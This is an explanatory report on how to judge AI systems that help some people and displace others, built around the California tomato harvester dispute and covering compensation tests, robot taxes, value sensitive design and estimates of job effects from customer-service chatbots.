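# Who decides what counts as a good outcome when an AI system helps some people and harms others

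## The question, and the case of the tomato harvester

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that take over a task tend to help some people and harm others. Firms that buy them save money and customers may get quicker service, while the workers who used to do the task can lose income, standing or their jobs. Whether the result is good overall depends on how much one group's gain should count against another's loss. People disagree about that and about who should decide.

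The standard and the authority to apply it are separate matters. A standard is a rule for calling an outcome good, such as when total income is highest, when the poorest people do best, or when nobody suffers a serious loss without agreeing to it. Authority is the right to pick a standard and act on it. Someone can believe that total income is the correct standard and still deny that a software company has the right to apply it to other people's livelihoods. Two people may also agree that parliament should decide but want opposite decisions from it.

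Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. The *target problem* is the task the builders want it to solve, together with their measure of success, perhaps the share of enquiries the chatbot closes without a human. The *distributional effect* is how the gains and losses are spread across groups, as distinct from their total. Customers who use the chatbot and the remaining staff who operate it are *direct stakeholders*. An agent who loses her job to the chatbot, or whom the company would otherwise have hired, is an *indirect stakeholder*, because it affects her even though she doesn't use it. Her loss is *displacement*, and she and the customers are all *affected people*. The chatbot can do very well on its target problem even if no one on the project has thought about the agent.

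How many agents will lose their jobs, and how soon they will find others, are factual questions. They are hard, and forecasts may be wrong, but evidence can help answer them. Whether shorter waits for a million customers are worth 500 jobs is a *value judgement*, a judgement about what is better or fairer, which facts alone cannot settle. People often confuse the two kinds of question, as they did in a dispute over tomatoes in California that ended in 1989. The dispute did not involve AI, but it raised every part of the question this report addresses.

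### A machine, and a tomato to suit it

Jack Hanna, a vegetable breeder at the University of California's Davis campus, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, began work in 1949 on a machine to pick tomatoes for canning. Their colleagues found the idea funny. According to de la Peña's (2013) history of the project, for ten years tomatoes burst on the blades, clung to the vine or collapsed under the weight of others in the bin. Hanna eventually began choosing plants for what the machine could handle instead of for flavour or looks. In 1959 the two men had a thick-skinned oval variety, VF-145, and a harvester that could pick it. The machine cut off the whole plant, shook the fruit loose and ran it past sorters who rode on either side.

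Growers took little interest at first, because they had cheap labour. Under the bracero programme, which ran from 1942 to 1964, Mexican men came to the United States on short farm-work contracts. According to Runsten and LeVeen's *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (1981), they made up 80 to 90 per cent of the peak workforce in the canning-tomato harvest in the programme's last years, and wages had hardly moved through the 1950s. Then Congress began to discuss ending the programme. Growers expected strikes, higher pay and too few pickers, and many people thought the whole crop might move to Mexico. The growers' association put money into a crash research programme. Growers' fears had some basis, since pay in the tomato harvest rose 26 per cent between 1964 and 1965. Runsten and LeVeen still object to the word "scarcity", because in their view growers lacked only people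 willing to do the work for very low wages and in poor conditions.

Growers switched to the harvester quickly. About 60 machines picked 1 per cent of the state's processing crop in 1963, by de la Peña's figures, and more than 1,450 picked 95 per cent of it in 1968. In a single year, the machines' share rose from 20 per cent to 70. The project succeeded by its builders' own measure, saving growers who adopted the harvester between $5.41 and $7.47 a ton. But the early machines suited growers with about 100 acres of tomatoes, and Runsten and LeVeen show that about 65 per cent of growers had fewer than that in 1964.

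### The lawsuit

The farm workers complained about both the machine and who had chosen it. Cesar Chavez, the president of the United Farm Workers union, set out their complaint in *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*, published in The Nation in March 1978. He wrote that the union did not oppose mechanization but wanted the university to do the other half of the job and develop programmes for the people who lost their work. James Kendrick, the university's vice president for agriculture, had replied that the university "does not decide public policy or compensate losers among conflicting societal interests". Chavez found it hard to understand how anyone could write people off as losers when they had no say in the matter.

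His union had already tried to deal with the machines in its contracts, without success, partly because a grower who agreed to terms still had to compete with growers who had not. It had also tried the state legislature, where a committee voted down two bills in 1977. One would have required a social impact study before public money went to mechanization research. The other would have taxed those who profited from the machines and used the proceeds to pay displaced workers.

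In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and 19 farm workers sued the university. They alleged that the harvester had put 18,000 farm workers out of jobs and that its $175,000 price had driven 3,500 growers out of business. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported these figures in 1987, and no court ever ruled on them. The university answered that its research helped big farms, small farms and consumers, and that the suit was a political attack on academic freedom. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, reports that rulings that year removed the factual charges, which concerned jobs, farm size, prices, rural life and unions, from the trial.

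The remaining issue concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for agricultural research at state universities. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh held that the university had violated the act by failing to consider the needs of small farmers, consumers and workers. He ordered the university to set up a process that would consider each group Congress had meant to benefit, with the small family farmer first, and gave it 90 days to produce a plan. In an editorial, *Setback for Research*, the Los Angeles Times argued that the act's aims conflict, since a tomato-picking machine arguably helps consumers and hurts small farmers and farm workers, and said it could not imagine a reasonable test that would satisfy all of those aims.

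An appeal court reversed Marsh in 1989. Writing for three judges in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, Low (1989) found that neither the Hatch Act nor the Department of Agriculture's rules required such a process. Low also noted that the university did not claim to have any procedure for assessing how its research affected a particular group, and that the trial court had never found that the research injured anyone. In Low's view, judges should not debate national farm policy. The university had disclaimed the decision, a legislative committee had declined to impose one, and the court would not make it either. Bob Bergland, the US Secretary of Agriculture, had claimed the decision around the start of 1980, when he announced that he would put no federal money into projects that saved farm labour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's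 *US farm aid to be steered clear of mechanization trend*.

### What happened to the jobs and the farms

The figure that critics of the harvester quote most is 32,000 lost jobs. It comes from a subtraction: Friedland and Barton (1975), in *Destalking the Wily Tomato*, put the harvest workforce at 50,000 in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. (The plaintiffs' reported figure for jobs *lost* was also 18,000, which may or may not be a coincidence.)

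Philip Martin and Alan Olmstead attacked this kind of reckoning in *Science* in 1985, and Martin, an economist at the Davis campus, reviewed the evidence again that July. The harvest workforce had shrunk from 44,000 in 1963 to about 8,000 in 1983. But over 85 per cent of the 1963 workers were braceros, whose programme Congress was about to end with or without the harvester. By the 1980s the harvest employed more American workers than in 1963, mostly Mexican-American women and their children, who sorted fruit on the machines. Martin wrote that one could argue the harvester had created jobs for Americans.

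This is a good point about cause and effect. A fair count of the jobs lost to the machine compares the later harvests with what would have happened without it, not with 1963. The gain for Americans was small, though, from 6,600 workers (15 per cent of 44,000) to at most 8,000 twenty years later. The argument also makes an easily missed value judgement by leaving out the Mexicans. Runsten and LeVeen include them and conclude that the real losers were migrant Mexican labourers, who would have had more work if growers had never adopted the machine. They also count as a loss the picking jobs that might have opened up for workers already living in California once the braceros had gone.

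Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor*, compared states that had relied on braceros with states that had not, to see whether the programme's end brought domestic farm workers more jobs or better pay. They could detect no benefit, and their explanation is that employers changed their technology or their crops instead. In tomatoes, then, the machine may well be why the hoped-for jobs never appeared. That is also displacement, though the people affected never held the jobs and so do not show up in a before-and-after count.

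A bigger crop also needed more people to plant, haul and can it. Brandt and French (1983), in *Mechanical Harvesting and the California Tomato Industry*, simulated the industry with and without the harvester. They found that this extra work offset "much, but not all" of the lost harvest labour, and that jobs shifted towards more skilled and better-paid work. In their simulation, prices were lower with the machine, and consumers gained the most in the long run. Chavez had argued the opposite, citing a 111 per cent rise in the price of canned tomatoes since 1964, compared with only 90 per cent for food in general. But Americans were eating nearly twice as many processed tomatoes each, because of pizza and pasta, so the price rise alone proves little about the machine.

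A simulation of this sort counts jobs without tracking what happened to individual workers. Runsten and LeVeen thought it very unlikely that displaced field workers had found jobs in the canneries. The sorters on the machines, about 80 per cent of them women, earned 15 to 25 cents an hour less than the pickers they replaced. Electronic sorters arrived in the mid-1970s and eliminated another 12,000 to 14,000 jobs, by one estimate, this time with no new jobs to offset the loss.

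The figures for farms are even less clear. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Martin reports that the number of tomato farms fell by only 36 per cent between 1959 and 1978, compared with 63 per cent between 1945 and 1964, when nearly everyone still picked by hand. Winner and Martin can hardly be counting the same farms. A table of growers by acreage for 1964, which Runsten and LeVeen reproduce, adds up to only 1,072 growers. Small growers did leave, and the harvester favoured large ones, but we don't know how many left because of it.

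By 1970, the economists Schmitz and Seckler had calculated that the harvester's gains far exceeded the losses. As Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* points out, nobody compensated the people who lost, and in most cases nobody had identified them.

### Harm without a plot

On the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of the harvester, asking who intended the harm is the wrong question. His argument does not depend on most of the disputed numbers. He noted that nobody had argued that the machine was the result of a plot, and Friedland and Barton had expressly cleared its developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. Winner argued instead that agricultural research at public universities had tended to favour large farms for decades. Scientific knowledge, invention and company profit reinforced one another, until a machine that only a large farm could use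 looked like plain progress and anyone who objected looked like an enemy of progress. In his phrase, the deck had been "stacked in advance". He compares this to the buses, pavements and buildings that kept disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect rather than anyone's active intention.

Winner also distinguishes between deciding whether to develop a thing at all and deciding, once it exists, which features it will have. Electronic sorting was a choice of feature, and it again changed the balance of wealth and power in the tomato fields.

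Winner's "no plot" fits Hanna and Lorenzen better than it fits the growers who bought their machine. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), an openly partisan article that the Agrarian Action Project helped to write, quotes the Davis dean of agriculture, Charles Hess, as saying that growers mechanize because they fear a strike. Runsten and LeVeen also treat the machine as a means of controlling labour. So a weaker workforce was probably part of the attraction for some buyers. *No Hands Touch the Land* supports Winner rather well on the university's role. Kendrick admitted to a state assembly committee that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the impact of its research. Friedland, a sociologist at the university's Santa Cruz campus, called this "social sleepwalking". He wanted to study a planned lettuce harvester before it reached the fields,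 but the administration would not fund him.

The plaintiffs lost, but the fight changed what researchers did. Carlisle-Cummins (2015), in *From Ketchup to California Cuisine*, credits the fight with bringing about the university's Small Farm Center, which opened in 1979, and a state-funded programme in sustainable agriculture. Martin told Capital Public Radio decades later that young engineers had seen that working on labour-saving machines wouldn't help their careers, and had moved to other work. Growers in the Salinas Valley now struggle to find enough people to cut lettuce and broccoli. Holding back a technology also harms some people, and they are no easier to identify beforehand than those harmed by introducing one.

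The people in this story already held rough versions of the four positions in the argument about AI. Kendrick's reply to the union comes close to the view that developers should build what is efficient and leave fairness to governments, which can tax the winners and help the losers. Marsh's order assumed that developers should weigh who gains and who loses before they go ahead. Chavez, who objected to the lack of a say as much as to the loss of jobs, wanted the people affected to share the decision. The sponsors of the two failed bills thought the public should decide, through laws passed by its elected representatives.

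## The view that developers should build what is efficient and leave fairness to taxes

Many economists would defend a version of Kendrick's reply to the farm workers' union. They would say a developer should aim for the largest total gain, and the legislature should use taxes and benefits to distribute it. Developers then don't need to judge how a picker's loss compares with a shopper's gain, and it isn't obvious that anyone gave them the right to impose such a judgment. Voters can at least remove legislators who distribute the gains badly.

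This approach works only if someone can recognise a larger total benefit without first judging who deserves what, and if taxes can share out the gains more cheaply than changes to the technology would.

### The compensation test

In the 1930s economists were unsure whether they could recommend any policy, since nearly every reform hurts someone. Their stock example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued that one could conclude the community gained overall only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for doing that.

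Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1939 that an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. He said that whether the landlords in his example should actually get the money was "a political question". *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes the passage.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, took up the idea in the same year. He compared judging an economy to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. Averaging the readings requires deciding how much weight to give each one, and Hicks pointed out that equal weights are only one choice among many. The *compensation test*, or Kaldor–Hicks rule, seemed to avoid this averaging. Under it, a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers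 in full and still gain, whether or not they pay. Economists call the change a Pareto improvement if the winners do pay, because nobody is then worse off, and a potential Pareto improvement if they don't.

Suppose the chatbot is worth $30 million to the company and its customers, and each of the 500 agents who lose their jobs would need $40,000 to be as well off as before. Full compensation would cost $20 million, leaving $10 million, so the chatbot passes the test even if the agents are paid nothing.

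Schmitz and Seckler (1970) did this kind of calculation for the tomato harvester in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*. They estimated the gross return to society at around 1,000 per cent of public and private spending on research and development. The net return was still highly favourable after subtracting what it would have cost to compensate displaced workers for their lost wages. People lose more than wages when they lose a job, but the return was so large that counting those other losses probably would not have changed the result.

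Schmitz and Seckler attributed the lack of compensation to the pickers being unorganised, which meant they didn't demand any. Despite the high return, they wanted policies that would spread the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly, and thought social scientists should help develop the institutions to do this.

### Why economists keep efficiency apart from distribution

Hicks had a practical reason for separating efficiency from fairness. He feared that an economist who objected to who would lose from a reform would pay lip service to its efficiency and then reject it, and that in time people would judge every measure by its fairness alone. He was also less sympathetic to people harmed by inventions than to other losers, because he thought it "probably a decisive consideration" that they ought to have allowed for the risk.

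Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the separation a mathematical basis in 1971. They considered a government that can set a different tax or subsidy for every product and every kind of labour, and can therefore choose what pickers take home independently of what growers are willing to pay them. Suppose that once the harvester exists, growers will keep all their pickers only if the wage falls from $20 an hour to $15. The government could tax harvesters until growers paid $20 again. It could also leave harvesters untaxed, add $5 an hour to the pickers' pay, and raise the money from those who gained from the harvesters.

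The pickers earn the same either way. But with the tax on harvesters, growers keep using people for work that a machine would do more cheaply, so the country has less to share out. What people can afford depends on the wages and prices they face after tax, and this government can set those directly. It could therefore allow full use of the machine, reach any distribution it could have reached by holding the machine back, and have something left over. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) concludes that under these conditions the best tax on robots is zero.

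No real government has so many taxes to choose from. Governments rely heavily on income tax, which discourages work, and this limits how much they can redistribute. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argued that shifting some redistribution to other rules would only add another inefficiency.

In their example, high earners pay 30 per cent of their income in tax, and an inefficient legal rule moves another 1 per cent of it to the poor. A high earner keeps 69 cents of each extra dollar, the same as under a 31 per cent income tax, and so has the same reason to work less. The rule also makes people behave wastefully in the activity it governs. Redistributing through the rule therefore distorts both work and that activity, while redistributing through the tax distorts only work. If the government scrapped the rule and raised the tax to 31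 per cent, it could give the poor just as much, and high earners would work just as hard, without the waste.

Kaplow and Shavell also give an example in which courts set accident damages by income. Compared with an efficient rule, the poorest people gain $500 and the richest lose $1,000. The income-based rule wastes $250 per person because rich people take too much care and poor people too little. Replacing it with the efficient rule and a steeper income tax leaves everyone as well off as before and raises tax revenue from $8,000 to $8,250 per person. The government can then give the extra $250 back. Kaplow and Shavell concede that in practice a few people might still lose.

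They were writing about law, but their reasoning also applies to developers. Suppose the chatbot company programs its chatbot to pass easy questions to human agents in order to save their jobs. Customers wait longer and pay more, and the agents keep their wages. If the government instead taxed the customers and paid the agents the same amount, the agents would be no poorer and the customers would get their answers sooner. Passing questions to agents also helps only the people who happen to hold those jobs, while an income tax can move money from all the rich to all the poor.

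The argument is weaker if people notice a tax on their pay more than an equal cost hidden in prices, because the hidden cost will then discourage work less. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, lists this among the conditions under which the best legal rule may not be the efficient one, along with tax evasion and behaviour that differs between rich and poor. Kaplow and Shavell had anticipated the point about hidden costs, but saw no reason why people would underestimate them rather than overestimate them.

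### If one developer holds back

Developers often add that restraint would achieve nothing, because a competitor would build the same thing. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, make a sweeping version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that developers cannot choose between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. In their view, agents that replace workers are worth so much more that someone will build them, and a developer can only speed up the process or "wait for others to initiate it".

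Barnett and colleagues draw their evidence from history. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly gave up building nuclear power, but it had coal and gas as substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, though they think one generation is too short a time to tell.

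These cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but weaker evidence about which features it will have or when it will arrive. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that people can steer which technologies develop first. The history of farm machinery gives some support to both views. Competition among growers helped defeat the union's attempts to bargain over the harvester. But when young engineers turned away from labour-saving farm machines after the lawsuit, no rival stepped in to mechanize lettuce, though this may be partly because delicate crops are hard for machines to handle.

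If someone else would have built the system anyway, a developer who builds it causes little of the harm or the good, and mainly affects when they happen. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry because they expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. But a delay can also matter a great deal to the people who lose out. A 60-year-old agent who keeps her job for another five years may never need to find a new one. Competition does not settle whether to favor the people who benefit from speed or those who benefit from delay.

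Barnett and colleagues think any country that declines to adopt AI will soon fall far behind. If governments believe this, they may be as reluctant to tax AI heavily as developers are to slow down, which would weaken the part of the view that relies on taxes.

### A change and its reversal can both pass

Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the compensation test in 1941. A change can pass the test, and then reversing that change can pass it too. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) gives an example from the legal philosopher Coleman. A man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. After a project, he has one unit of wheat and she has two of cotton. Each would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

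The project passes the test. Once it is complete, the woman could give the man one unit of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to the two units of wheat he started with, and she would still have the one unit of cotton she started with. Undoing the project also passes. Back at the start, the man could give the woman one unit of wheat. She would then have one unit of each, which she prefers to the two units of cotton she had after the project, and he would have one unit of wheat, the same as after the project. By this test, each situation is better than the other.

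Scitovsky called such a result absurd and proposed a double test, in which a change must pass the test and its reversal must fail it. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Paul Samuelson thought in 1950 that even this was too weak. A change can pass the double test because of how the goods happen to be divided at the start. Samuelson wanted to compare every way of dividing what each situation makes available, and to call the new situation better only if it does better across the whole range of divisions.

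The defenders reply that reversals are rare. Just and colleagues show that if the economy's productive capacity stays the same, a reversal requires a good that at least one person wants less of as they grow richer. If capacity changes, it requires a change that makes more of some combinations of goods possible and less of others. New technology normally adds possibilities without removing any, they argue, and that rules reversals out. (One of the three, Andrew Schmitz, was also the Schmitz of the harvester study.)

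This seems mostly right for AI. A firm that can buy a chatbot can still hire agents, just as a grower who could buy a harvester could still hire pickers. The flaw Scitovsky found is a good reason not to define social progress by the test, but it probably does little to weaken the claim that a labour-saving machine increases what a society can produce.

### The payment that nobody has to make

The complaint that possible compensation helps nobody is harder to answer. The company could have given the displaced agents $20 million, but it did not, so they still bear their losses. The test also counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, because it includes no *distributional weight*, a multiplier that makes a poorer person's dollar count for more.

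Hicks saw the problem himself. He wrote that reformers had usually not compensated the people they harmed, and that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think losers should always get compensation. He regarded that as a question of distribution, on which people's interests would always conflict. But he proposed a stricter standard than the rule that now carries his name. He asked economists to consider each reform together with some plan for compensation, and to withhold approval until they had judged the effects of both. If the best workable plan reduced output, that loss had to count against the reform. He expected economists would then have to reject many measures that offered only a small gain.

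Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that the test requires that the winners could really pay the losers. Finding the losers, measuring their losses and sending the money can be expensive. In the chatbot example, if these steps cost $12 million, they would wipe out the $10 million surplus and the chatbot would fail the test.

Defenders can accept all this and claim less for the test. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. On that reading, passing the test shows that there is more to share, but no one should call the result good for society until they know how it was shared. Defenders may also argue that people who lose from one innovation gain from many others, at least as shoppers, so almost everyone comes out ahead over a lifetime. This is plausible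 for someone who suffers one small loss, but much less so for someone who loses a career at 50.

So the view depends on the legislature acting, and California's did not act on the harvester. Whether governments generally do better is an empirical question. Kaplow and Shavell considered the worry that legislatures redistribute too little, and replied that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing and presumably reversing it. That reply works less well for developers, because a legislature can overturn a court's rule it dislikes but is unlikely to order a company to replace more of its staff.

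### When taxes cannot reach the losers

Costinot and Werning examined what a government should do when its taxes are less precise than Diamond and Mirrlees assumed. In their model, income tax depends only on how much people earn, so the government cannot subsidize pickers without also subsidizing other workers on the same income. A tax on robots can then be worthwhile, because it slows their adoption and so raises the pre-tax wages of the workers they hurt.

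They derive a formula for the size of this tax. In slightly simplified notation:

t = ∫ τ(z) · [x(z) / R] · [ε_H / (ε_M + 1)] · g(z) dz

Here z is a worker's rank in the wage distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. At each rank, τ(z) is the income tax rate on an extra dollar and x(z) is earnings. R is total spending on robots. ε_M measures how much more people work when their pay rises, and ε_H measures the same response without the effect of being richer. g(z) is the percentage by which the wage gap between neighbouring ranks widens when the number of robots rises by 1 per cent.

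More robots widen the gaps in pay. To leave people at every rank as well off as before, the government has to adjust the income tax to offset this. People then work less, and tax revenue falls. The formula sets the tax on robots based on that lost revenue. If robots changed all wages in the same proportion, g would be zero and so would the tax. The formula does not depend on how much the government cares about the poor, because the calculation holds the distribution of well-being fixed.

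Costinot and Werning used Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimates of industrial robots' effect on American wages between 1990 and 2007. Their main result is a tax of 4.28 per cent on the value of a robot, with alternatives from 3.83 to 6.42 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news office article, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 per cent. A tax in either range would hardly stop a firm from buying a robot that saves it much money. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

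The answer changes a great deal if the government cannot adjust its income tax. In a simulated economy, Costinot and Werning found that the best policy then ranged from a subsidy of about 11 per cent to a tax of about 126 per cent, depending on how much the government favoured the poor. With an adjustable income tax, the range was only 0 to 5.43 per cent. Even the very large taxes did far less good than reforming the income tax. In a simple version of their model, they also found that the best tax falls as robots improve, even while inequality rises. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that technological progress is "always welcome" even when the government's taxes are limited. This result is the most useful one for the view that developers should simply build, but it assumes that the government sets the taxes it does have as well as possible.

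The numbers may not apply to AI. In 2007 the United States had slightly more than one industrial robot per thousand workers, and total earnings were 245 times what firms spent on robots. AI systems could account for a much larger share of spending and affect different jobs. If they mainly lowered the pay of well-paid office workers, they could narrow wage gaps instead of widening them, and the same formula would then imply a subsidy.

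That possibility shows a limit of the whole approach. Costinot and Werning measure how wages are spread across ranks and do not track individuals. If a translator falls from the eightieth percentile to the fortieth and someone else takes her place, nothing in the formula changes. Kaplow and Shavell likewise say they are discussing the overall distribution of income, not whether anyone deserves a payment. A good income tax may limit inequality and still give the translator nothing, because she isn't poor. Her complaint is that she lost what she had, and addressing it would require a payment that depends on the loss.

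Other losers live where the taxes do not apply. An American income tax could do little for the Mexican labourers who lost work to the tomato harvester once their contracts had ended and they had gone home. The same would be true of call-centre agents in Manila who lose their work to a chatbot bought by a company in Chicago. Costinot and Werning mention the extreme case in which a government has no means of redistributing. They write that once a new technology creates even one loser there, someone has to apply a standard of welfare, and "the status quo may be preferred". The company in Chicago is close to that case. Neither country's government can both tax the winners and pay the losers, so the company cannot leave the value judgement to a tax authority.

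## The view that developers should weigh who gains and who loses

The company in Chicago has to choose a design for its chatbot whether or not it thinks about the agents in Manila. It could buy a system that answers customers directly, or one that drafts replies for agents to check and send. Both might use the same language model and cost about the same to build, but they would affect the agents very differently. Some people conclude that whoever chooses between such designs is already deciding who gains and who loses, and should be accountable for the result.

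This argument applies even when nobody intends harm. Kendrick said that the University of California did not decide public policy, yet its harvester favoured large growers. Similarly, a developer may decline to think about the agents her system could replace. But if she measures success by the share of enquiries closed without a human, a design that replaces them will score better, even if nobody has discussed what happens to them.

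People who fund AI systems tend to bear little of the loss those systems cause. According to *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), automation lowers the value of skilled labour but leaves investors largely unaffected, because their wealth comes from owning capital.

### Value sensitive design

In the 1990s, the information scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value sensitive design, a method for making such choices deliberately. Designers are supposed to move back and forth between its three parts, which are conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

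In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects and what those people have at stake. The terms "direct stakeholder" and "indirect stakeholder" come from this method. To find the indirect stakeholders, designers can list everyone who will use the system and then ask whose work, money or privacy each use affects. For the customer-service system, the users, or direct stakeholders, are customers, supervisors and any agents who check drafts. The indirect stakeholders include dismissed agents, people who would have applied for their jobs, and agents at rival firms. One person can be both, since an agent might use the drafting tool and later lose her job to it.

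Designers also have to say what they mean by each value. "Autonomy" could mean an agent's freedom to reject a draft or a customer's freedom to insist on a human, and a design can provide one without the other.

The empirical investigation involves checking these ideas against what people think and do. In one of the group's studies, a camera sent live video of a university plaza to large screens in offices. The researchers studied the office workers and also surveyed 750 people in the plaza, who were indirect stakeholders. Women were more concerned about the camera than men were. A customer-service company could run both designs for a few months and measure waiting times, errors and pay. It could also ask agents whether checking drafts all day is worse than writing replies, and find out what happened to those who left.

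In the technical investigation, designers examine how particular features help or harm the values they have identified, then change the features. Suppose 100,000 enquiries arrive each week and an agent can handle 200. If the chatbot replies only when its estimated chance of being right is at least 95 per cent, it might handle 40,000 enquiries and leave work for 300 agents. At a threshold of 80 per cent, it might handle 70,000 and leave work for 150. An engineer could quickly choose between these thresholds to balance speed against errors, but the choice would also affect 150 jobs.

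Sometimes a new design removes a conflict between values. For example, the chatbot could take over only as many enquiries as departing agents used to handle, so that nobody is dismissed, though fewer people would be hired. When a conflict remains, Friedman's group suggests that designers first avoid "value dams", which are features that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few, and then follow "value flows", which are features that many people would like. Under this rule, 300 agents who strongly object could outweigh a million customers who mildly prefer quicker answers. This is nearly the opposite of the compensation test, which adds up dollars. But designers still have to make a value judgement about how many objectors make a dam and how strongly they must object.

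It also gives developers no obvious point at which to stop looking for affected people. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, report criticism that such a broad category can hide the people who are already worst off, and ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system is open to the public. One sensible response is to put more effort where more is at risk. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Data Justice in Practice*, a guide for developers from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, recommend matching the degree of engagement to a project's context, scale and potential impact. This helps more with a customer-service system, whose likely losers are easy to name, than with a language model that millions of people use for different things.

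Buyers can also defeat the purpose of a careful design. Suppose the vendor sells only the drafting tool, and each agent can now handle 300 enquiries a week instead of 200. The company can answer the same number of customers with a third fewer agents. If it dismisses the others, the vendor could fairly say that the company made that decision.

Still, vendors influence what buyers do. A vendor that charges for each agent using its tool earns more when the company keeps its agents, while one that charges for each enquiry closed without a human earns more when the company lets them go. The vendor also chooses the default threshold and which results managers see. So the vendor shares responsibility with the buyer.

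### Estimating the effect on jobs and pay

Whether a tool assists or replaces workers is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to them. Klinova and Korinek (2021) make this point in *AI and Shared Prosperity* about "human-augmenting" AI, a term some AI firms had begun using in sales pitches. Katya Klinova worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and other groups, and Anton Korinek is an economist. They wrote seven questions with which a developer who knows no economics could estimate whether a system will raise or lower demand for labour, and for whose. They focused on demand for labour because most people live mainly on what they earn, and workers may lose pay, jobs or both when demand falls.

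They tried the questions on customer-service chatbots and on driverless vehicles that deliver groceries:

| Question | Chatbot | Grocery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses work directly, and where? | Service agents, with large centres in the United States, India and the Philippines | Delivery workers, many of them in insecure gig work |
| Who gains work directly, and where? | Engineers, sales staff and managers, in fewer jobs and fewer places | Similar staff, plus people who pick and load orders |
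| Does cheaper or better output create work? | Some, across the whole company | More deliveries, but hardly more groceries |
| What happens to suppliers? | They sell less office space and equipment, unless the company grows | Little |
| What happens to rivals and substitutes? | Rivals may lose sales and cut staff | People buy fewer cars and use less public transport |
| What happens to goods and services used alongside it? | Little | Small vendors outside shops may lose some trade |
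| How do wages adjust? | They fall for unskilled workers and rise for AI engineers | Much the same, but many drivers could become pickers |

The effect of cheaper output is the hardest to predict. A tool that lets each worker produce more reduces the number of workers needed for the same output. It also lets the firm cut its price, and if customers then buy much more, the firm may need at least as many workers as before. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

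If labour is the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, this reasoning fits into one formula:

N₁ / N₀ = (1 + a)^(ε − 1)

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of workers before and after, a is the rise in output per worker, and ε is the elasticity. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers and a tool makes each of them 10 per cent more productive. The firm will need 1,100 workers if ε is 2, 1,000 if ε is 1, and about 953 if ε is 0.5. If it keeps the saving instead of cutting its price, it will need only 909.

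Customer service is a harder case for the workers, because it is usually a small part of what a company sells. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, who account for 4 per cent of its costs, and a chatbot replaces half of them. Ignoring the cost of the chatbot, the company can cut its prices by about 2 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, sales and enquiries each rise by about 4 per cent. The company then needs 520 agents, so 480 still lose their jobs.

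The rest of the company grows too. If it has 10,000 other workers, it might hire 400 more, which nearly makes up for the loss. But some of the new sales probably came from rivals, who may cut staff. A new warehouse job in Ohio also doesn't help an agent in Manila. This is why Klinova and Korinek ask about workers' skills and locations as well as the total number of jobs. They conclude that the chatbot is likely to increase inequality, and that the grocery vehicle probably does less harm to unskilled workers.

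The seven questions usually show the direction of an effect but not its size, and they leave out the quality of the work. Klinova and Korinek give the example of a system that replaces 1 million good jobs with 3.5 million insecure or dehumanising ones at the same pay. This raises demand for labour, but they think it would be hard to call the change good for workers.

### Whose responsibility is the loss?

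Klinova and Korinek also argue that developers should act on the answers. If society considers it fair for developers to disrupt the labour market, workers have to retrain and taxpayers have to support them. If it considers this unethical, developers have to consider jobs when they decide what to build. Klinova and Korinek favour the second arrangement and compare displacing workers to pollution, which harms people other than the polluter. A company should cut its emissions even where there is no carbon tax, and they think the same applies to a company whose technology puts people out of work.

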